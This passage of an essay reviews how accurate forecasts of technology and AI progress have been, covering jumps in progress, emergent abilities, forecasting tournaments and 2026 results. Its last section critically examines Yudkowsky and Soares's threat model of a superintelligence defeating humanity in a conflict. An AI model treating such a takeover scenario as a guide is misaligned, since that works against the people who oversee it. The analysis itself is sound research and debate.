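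Luu found some better forecasters, all of whom knew their subject in depth. About half of the predictions that programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004 were right, and in the 1990s Microsoft executives described in impressive detail how important the web would become. But Luu chose these people from memory, partly because they had been right, and admits that this may bias the comparison. Steve Ballmer, also of Microsoft, had equally good information but said there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting a significant market share.

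### Too much hope or too much doubt

In most fields, forecasters were more often too optimistic than too pessimistic about the technologies they confidently expected. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast had not arrived by 2000, including artificial moons to light large areas at night. Alvin Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean long before 2000. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu notes that the actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year, and that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

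Forecasts about computing and communication were the exception, since most of what people expected arrived. Forecasts about military technology had mixed results. In Kott and Perconti's collection, one forecaster said lasers would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020, while two others said an aircraft's laser would be able to destroy other aircraft.

Mullins and Fye both found that predicted events that did happen were about as likely to come earlier than predicted as later. This comparison misses a good deal of over-optimism because it leaves out events that had not happened. Of the 423 forecasts that Mullins analysed statistically, 236 had come about, and the average error excludes the other 187. If someone predicts human hibernation for 1990 and it never happens, the mistake does not affect the average.

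Experts can expect too many developments and still predict too late a date for those that happen. Mullins's analysis included 58 forecasts from expert opinion, nearly all from a 1964 study at the research institute RAND. Only 19 described events that had happened, but those events happened about six years earlier, on average, than predicted.

The evidence on how accurate doubters have been consists only of impressions. After reading many old predictions, Muehlhauser writes in *Futurism's Track Record* that he thinks respectable opinion has almost always massively underestimated what would become feasible, while futurists judged feasibility much better but tended to expect things too soon. A commenter disagreed, citing a book on failed predictions, and said that excessive optimism was more common. Both may be right, because most respectable people never published a forecast that could be checked.

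The same commenter gives an example of people correctly predicting a machine but not its effect. Writers imagined airships from the late seventeenth century on, and inventors eventually built them. Many of those writers expected airships to capture cities or sink navies, but airships could do neither.

### Measuring a jump

A hit rate counts surprises but does not measure how large they were. A research group wanted to know how often technologies improve abruptly, as a baseline for what to expect from AI, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes what the group found in 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Its measure is the one used above for a capability jump:

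*jump in years = (new value − value the trend predicted) / yearly progress before the jump*

If the earlier progress was exponential, the same sum uses logarithms, so that the rate is a number of doublings per year.

Explosives are the clearest case of a jump in progress. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of that explosive. This figure rose from 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945.

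- On a straight-line trend, effectiveness had risen by 1.5 in 1,000 years, or 0.0015 a year. The new weapons exceeded the trend by about 4,498, which is 3 million years of progress.
- On an exponential trend, effectiveness had doubled twice in 1,000 years, or once every 500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11.1 more doublings, which is roughly 5,600 years of progress.

The answers differ by a factor of more than 500, but either way no one extending the earlier trend would have predicted the bomb. In other cases, the size of the jump depends on which curve one extends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending that curve instead reduces the jump to 11 to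 13 years.

Ten events each produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend. Of the trends studied, 32% contained at least one such jump, and 53% contained a jump of some kind, counting smaller and more doubtful ones. These percentages are upper limits, because the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 1% per decade.

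A large jump in a technology's performance may have little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, according to *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*. But a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words, and the telegraph failed after a month.

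All three cases concern a single feature of a product, and someone can usually set a record on one feature by giving up something else. Grace found an average of two large jumps per trend for such features, compared with 0.3 for other measures. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in power per kilogram, but at first they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction. People who want to find a jump, or to explain one away, can often choose a measure that supports their view. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* accuses people who play down the suddenness of nuclear weapons of doing this.

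Some famous inventions produced no clear jump in progress. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling fast before penicillin was widely available. AlexNet, the first item on Yudkowsky and Soares's list of jumps in AI, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend on its benchmark, and that trend was very short. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

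A jump may still be a useful warning that further progress will be faster than before. In 15 of the trends the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

### Steady progress that nobody sees

Some jumps come from gradual progress that the usual measure doesn't capture. In 1919 the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic without stopping averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, when the Wrights' machine could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the best liners averaged a few years later. These improvements didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until an aeroplane could fly 1,600 miles without landing.

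The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was even more certain to break the Atlantic crossing record by a wide margin. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace points out that forecasters could have predicted this jump from the steady improvement of rockets, but not from the crossing times of ships and aeroplanes alone.

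The same thing happens when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. If each of 20 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.8, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. At 0.98 per step, it succeeds about 67% of the time. Suppose a system halves its error rate every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 20% | 1% |
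| 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 78% |

The left-hand measure, errors per step, improves at the same rate throughout. Someone who scores only finished tasks sees almost no success for two years and then a rapid rise. By AI Impacts' measure, with a straight-line trend, the result in year 3 is a jump of more than eight years of progress, although errors per step show no jump. A small test can make the change look even more sudden, because in year 2 a test of 50 tasks would more often than not record no successes.

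### Emergent abilities

This was the main issue in a dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues had described some abilities as emergent, meaning that larger models had them but smaller ones didn't, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved quickly.

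Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. An addition problem marked right only if every digit is correct resembles the 20-step task. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that most of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under only a few scoring methods, which gave no partial credit.

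The reply explains why the curves looked so steep, but the change in what a model can do still matters. An answer with four of five digits correct is useless to a person who needs the sum. An attacker who needs all twenty steps of a break-in to work is harmless in year 1 of the table and dangerous in year 5. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smoother measure often exists, and somebody who tracks it may see the change coming, but they did not show that anybody will choose the right measure in time.

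By 2026, the original disagreement matters less than the question of what to measure. In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and more than a hundred experts write that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Systems released since then can do much longer tasks. By measuring the length of the tasks that systems can finish, people can extrapolate a trend even when success on individual tasks comes suddenly.

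Such a trend leaves a lot out. Bengio and colleagues describe abilities as "jagged" because systems could answer expert science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. They also found that systems struggled to recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. A system that learns to notice and repair its mistakes no longer fails whenever one step goes wrong, so its success rate on long tasks could rise much faster than its error rate per step would suggest. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

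Measuring the steps also requires knowing what the task is. A company can track its model's progress at arithmetic or hacking because somebody thought of testing those abilities, but it has no past results to extrapolate from for an ability that nobody has thought of.

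## Forecasts of AI compared with what happened

The best-known early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Since 2021 forecasters have more often underestimated AI, at least in how well it would do on tests. These recent forecasts are better evidence than two famous quotations, because many people answered the same questions and the records include their wrong answers as well as their right ones.

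### One survey, asked twice

In 2016 Katja Grace asked leading AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds and writing a high school history essay. She got 352 replies. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT appeared, Alexander checked their median dates and found that six were too early and six too late. The median date for the history essay was 2023, which is when Alexander thinks AI reached that milestone.

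In the summer of 2022, Grace asked about 740 researchers, most of them new, the same questions. This time nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and none came later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

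Alexander suspects that people asked when AI will reach a milestone choose a distance that sounds reasonable. If "hard but not impossible" always means six years, researchers will answer 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then reaches the milestone in 2023, the first group will be wrong by one year and the second by five, though both reasoned in the same way. In the six years between the actual surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about half the shift this theory implies. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have been accurate partly by luck.

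### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest in which professional forecasters competed for prizes by predicting AI's best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems on which the best AI then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted that the best score would be 12.7% in June 2022, and it was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1%, and AI scored about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat worse at recognising pictures altered to fool it.

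AI passed 50% on MATH about three years earlier than the forecasters had expected, which was 2025. The contest's website limited how much uncertainty they could express, which explains part of the error. But Steinhardt also paid a separate group with a strong record, who had no such limit, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. They gave only about a one in four chance to a score above 50%.

The size of the surprise on MATH also depended on when the contest closed. The 50.3% result came out on the last eligible day, and the record until then was about 7%. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Forecasters adjusted afterwards. Steinhardt entered his own predictions for June 2023, and the MATH result of 69.6% was slightly below the middle of his range.

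Forecasts on a larger set of questions erred in both directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored forecasts from a tournament that Open Philanthropy funded on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. It covered the 69 questions that had clear answers by then. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI, since the supercomputers in one of them mostly run scientific simulations.

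The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared experts with superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

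| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four outcomes was two to four times as probable under the experts' view of AI as under the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these likelihood ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models led to all four, so they are not independent, and the true ratio must be much lower.

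Forecasts of climate technology suggest another reason for caution about the experts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because they were enthusiastic about their own field and it happened to advance quickly.

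Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than extending the current trend, or even assuming no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend.

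### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely were forecasting benchmark results much better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which the group AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. A year later, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the actual results.

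| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
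| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so forecasters who answered after the announcement had much less of the rise left to predict. The forecasters were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

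Even so, respondents underestimated hacking ability and revenue. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extended the trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but correcting it does not remove the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the true rate of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

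The survey's median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many respondents had argued correctly that a model would struggle to devise a truly new threat. But the rating could also rise if a model gave significant help to people with only basic training, which they had not expected.

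*2025 in AI predictions*, by contrast, collects notable forecasts that people volunteered in public, and finds that those about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The collection also notes that people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make striking predictions about it, which is a reason to discount this pattern. The AI Digest survey had less of this problem because everyone answered the same questions.

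### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, who wrote about Cortés and Pizarro, now leads the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's early predictions. They estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace, which means that a predicted year of progress would take about eighteen months. By July 2026 they thought the pace was more like 75%.

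The 65% figure averages very different results. The scenario predicted that AI would go from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Weighting every prediction equally, rather than every category, raises the figure to 75% or 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse measure.

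In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%. The update drops the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and this may explain part of the increase. Two of the scenario's claims about society had also failed. A survey showed no rise in public concern about AI, and the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects into one national effort.

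These forecasters had a reason to be generous in grading their own work, but they judged themselves too optimistic and published numbers that others could check. Their forecast of AI progress was about a third too fast, which was a good result given that most other forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was.

### Who did best up to October 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviews eighteen months of AI forecasts, including his own. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that expecting what the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well. This rule is forgiving,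 since it allows for delays of up to three times the promised period.

Many of the forecasts Todd uses come from a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. When he joined the panel in August 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. About eight months before Todd's forecast, the AI Digest respondents had correctly predicted a higher score for an earlier date, so they were more accurate than most of the panel despite having older information.

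The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. In May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

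Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster rate would last. His forecasts therefore often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread the early part of the curve, which is a form of exponential growth bias. When a score grows by doubling, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

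He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The largest forecasting errors concerned mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025, and forecasters have often had to predict when AI would solve another.

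| Forecast made | Forecasters | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI researchers, reported in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* | in 27 years, about 2050 |
| December 2024 | More than 1,000 AI researchers, reported by Todd | about 2054 |
| After October 2024 | 17 people in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) | December 2035 |
| 2025 | The Forecasting Research Institute's panel | about 20% by 2030 |
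| 2025 | Todd | 7% by December 2027 |

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had therefore predicted an event less than two years away about 28 years too late. Their forecast was also slightly later than that of the researchers surveyed in 2023, despite a year of rapid progress.

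In November AI produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner at which someone asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. AI had already proved a weaker version with most of the same consequences for number theory. The next morning he learned that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to produce the proof, which is 17.4 million lines long.

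The person at dinner took it for granted that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis and was wrong only about when. This is a single case, told because of a striking coincidence. Other people were less surprised. One of Aaronson's readers had bet a penny that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027, and Aaronson's nine-year-old son said he was not even surprised at this point.

A few insiders were nearly right about when AI would solve its first Millennium problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. An OpenAI model did so about twenty months later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that his forecast depended most on how far he believed Hassabis. Mayland had to weigh Hassabis's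 knowledge against what Hassabis stood to gain, much as Locke advised for judging witnesses. He put the probability of a solution by 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median.

Doubting such witnesses was reasonable. One failed prediction for 2025 was a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem that year. It was only nine months too early, but a listener at the time could not have known that it was closer to the truth than the surveys of researchers.

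The panel's scores on this question will understate the surprise, because a solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication. Mayland noticed this rule and gave a probability of only 2% for 2027. He will almost certainly score well, although AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline. Anyone who counts the scores without reading the rules will conclude that the doubters were right.

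### The new dates of November 2026

Forecasts of more powerful AI also changed sharply that autumn. The AI Futures Project had already been moving its dates for milestones such as the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of the year. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030.

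In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance in November that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

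Their main reason was an investigation of Anthropic by METR. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. METR measured progress with an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on this index since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which agrees with the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues use. In their own model's August forecasts, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version.

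At this rate, AI advances nearly as much in one year as it previously did in two. This speedup is small compared with the capability jumps in explosives or ship sizes. The forecasters changed their forecasts substantially because they took it as a sign that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a rate of progress that keeps rising soon matters more than a single gain.

The estimate is also uncertain. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR called the 80% a guess. It removed from the public version its evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change, so outsiders cannot check that step.

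Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new dates move in the right direction but somewhat too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also says people should have changed their minds months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing this acceleration. Kokotajlo's dates give this criticism some support. A forecaster who can tell which way his next revision will go should make it now. Several revisions in the same direction may therefore mean he is reacting too slowly. But the group's dates had moved later during 2025, and three revisions are too few to show a habit.

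Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The panel's definition requires an AI that can outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The survey came before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, and the panelists may have changed their forecasts since.

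Some people who think AGI is a long way off also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how well the scores measure progress towards AI that can do every job. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them sooner. Scoring more benchmark forecasts will therefore do little to settle the dispute over when AGI will arrive.

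Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, finds that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers in one large survey expected machines to outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but did not expect full automation of every *occupation* until 2116.

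### Errors of date and missing questions

Nearly all the scored mistakes were about when something would happen, how fast, or how large its effect would be. Forecasters in 2021 expected AI to pass 50% on MATH, but three years later than it did. People expected both revenue and carbon capture to grow, but underestimated revenue and overestimated carbon capture. Mayland gave an 80% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

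Clear cases of disbelief are rarer. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Todd mentions that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a 2025 prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, about AI's coming success in mathematics, though Marcus may have been objecting only to the date.

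The questions make disbelief hard to detect. If a question closes in 2025, a forecaster who thinks the feat is impossible but gives it 1% to be safe will answer about the same as one who confidently expects it in 2040. The superforecasters' 2.3% for an Olympiad gold could reflect either view, and only their answers for later years could show which.

This record cannot show failures to imagine a development, and neither could the science-fiction writers' scores. Grace's 2016 list included Angry Birds, Lego and a five-kilometre race for robots, but not finding security flaws in software, which AI now does well enough to worry governments. People had thought of it, since the American defence agency DARPA held a contest for automatic hacking programs that same year, but the 352 researchers have no score for it because it was not on the list.

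A benchmark also has a maximum score and uses problems with known answers. FrontierMath could show that AI was getting better at hard mathematics, but once a system scores 94%, the benchmark can measure little further improvement. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving such problems and having new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. In programming, a trial in early 2025 suggested a larger gap between test scores and practical work, because experienced developers worked more slowly with AI that scored well on coding tests. Forecasters could not tell from benchmarks how large the gap would be for a new ability.

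AI forecasters will not easily escape this limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems predict future events about as accurately as superforecasters do, but these systems are also answering questions that somebody has already thought to ask.

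## What past surprises imply about more capable AI

A tournament can score forecasts only of abilities that somebody has thought to ask about. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about the others. The argument of their sixth chapter comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

- Groups with worse technology have lost to methods they did not think possible.
- A superintelligence would understand more of how the world works than people do.
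- People understand some fields poorly, especially biology and the mind, so those fields probably contain methods that nobody has thought of.
- People should therefore expect to lose a conflict with a superintelligence, without being able to say how.

This conclusion is only about what would happen in a conflict with a superintelligence, not whether anyone will build one or whether its aims would clash with ours.

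The history of Mexico supports only a weaker form of the first premise. The Mexica lost largely for reasons they had not imagined, such as smallpox and the number of Spanish ships, but neither was a cleverer enemy's secret method.

### The adviser of 1825

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an adviser in 1825 whose country has to fight an army from 2025. He could not describe a guided missile or a satellite, but he would be right to expect defeat. This example is more convincing than the beach story because nobody doubts who would win.

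However, the enemy army in this example arrives fully equipped. A single engineer from 2025, sent back without tools, would know about aircraft and antibiotics but would have great trouble making either. A superintelligence could probably use the internet and pay people to work for it, but it would start out more like the engineer than the army because it would still have to turn its knowledge into equipment.

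The example of refrigerator plans sent back a thousand years is meant to show that building a future invention can be easy, since the smith needs only the tools he has. But those tools may not be good enough. The machine needs a piston that fits its cylinder closely enough to hold compressed air, and James Watt, who patented his steam engine in 1769, struggled to get a good enough cylinder until John Wilkinson built a new boring machine in 1774. Only some future inventions would work with today's tools, and a single example cannot show how many.

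Yudkowsky's prediction about protein folding is the only one of these examples that really happened. Doubters asked how he knew the problem could be solved at all. One good answer is that many proteins in nature constantly fold into their working shapes by themselves. Another is that a designer only has to predict how some useful proteins fold, not every possible one.

AlphaFold shows that software can predict protein structures, which many people thought nearly impossible. It did so by learning from well over a hundred thousand structures that experimenters had worked out since the early 1970s, not by reasoning alone. Its success confirms only one step of Yudkowsky's scenario.

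### What physics rules out

People know far more physics now than they did in 1519 or 1825, which should leave less room for surprises. For explosives, we can estimate how much less. A kilogram of gunpowder releases about 3 million joules, so someone in 1825 who allowed for a tenfold improvement would have expected 30 million. A kilogram of uranium-235 that splits completely releases about 80 trillion joules, about 27 million times as much as gunpowder.

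Today the same person could use Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², which gives about 90,000 trillion joules for a kilogram of matter. That is only about 1,100 times the energy from splitting a kilogram of uranium, and nobody knows a practical way to get close to it. Unless physicists are badly wrong about something basic, there can't be another surprise in energy per kilogram as large as the one the adviser missed.

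Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that knowing the laws of physics does not tell us what every arrangement of atoms will do. By the late 1920s, physicists had the equations that govern the atoms in a protein, but nobody could reliably predict the shapes of most proteins until AlphaFold. This is why their third premise concerns biology and the mind instead of basic physics.

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of how far biology may be from the physical limits. In 1998 Rob Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure tank made of diamond or a similar crystal. He calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres. Filled to only 1,000, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Nobody has built one. Yudkowsky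 and Soares accept that the design might not work, but they point out that its failure would not rule out every alternative.

Much may be possible beyond what biology has achieved, but there are limits. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that a superintelligence could do practically anything, and points out that even a mind with unlimited computing power would have to obey physical laws. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of long-range weather forecasts, which are worthless however clever the forecaster, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow over time.

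Another reader replies that controlling an unstable system can be easier than predicting it. For example, fusion researchers hold a chaotic, extremely hot gas in place by correcting its movements very quickly. That works inside a machine built for the purpose, but it is much less clear that anyone could control a continent's weather this way.

A surprising invention may be one that people had already thought of. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that what an AI develops may be "something that humans had at least considered", even if they had failed to make it work. In that case, people would have misjudged its effect or when it would arrive, as many did with the aeroplane.

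### Waiting for experiments

A superintelligence would also need experiments, materials and factories. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this objection in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip on horseback, with two hours of travel and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast. The general formula is

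*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)*

where *f* is the share of the time that can be sped up and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. If a research project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments, thinking that much faster makes the whole project just under ten times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than ten times faster.

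Yudkowsky and Soares reply that intelligence can also reduce the waiting. A good enough researcher may find the answer in old data, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. If such methods cut the waiting to a fifth, the project goes about fifty times faster. The speedup therefore depends much more on how far thinking can replace testing than on how fast the AI thinks.

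Yudkowsky and Soares's examples don't settle how far that is. The Human Genome Project mapped most of the genome in its last two years with better methods, but it still took about thirteen years instead of the expected fifteen. Astronomers tested Einstein's general theory of relativity during the solar eclipse of 1919, but the theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so Yudkowsky and Soares think careful people could have accepted it without waiting for the eclipse.

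Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit since 1859. They first attributed it to an unseen planet, which was reasonable because similar reasoning had led them to Neptune. Their failure to find the planet helped rule out that explanation, so the eventual explanation depended partly on observation.

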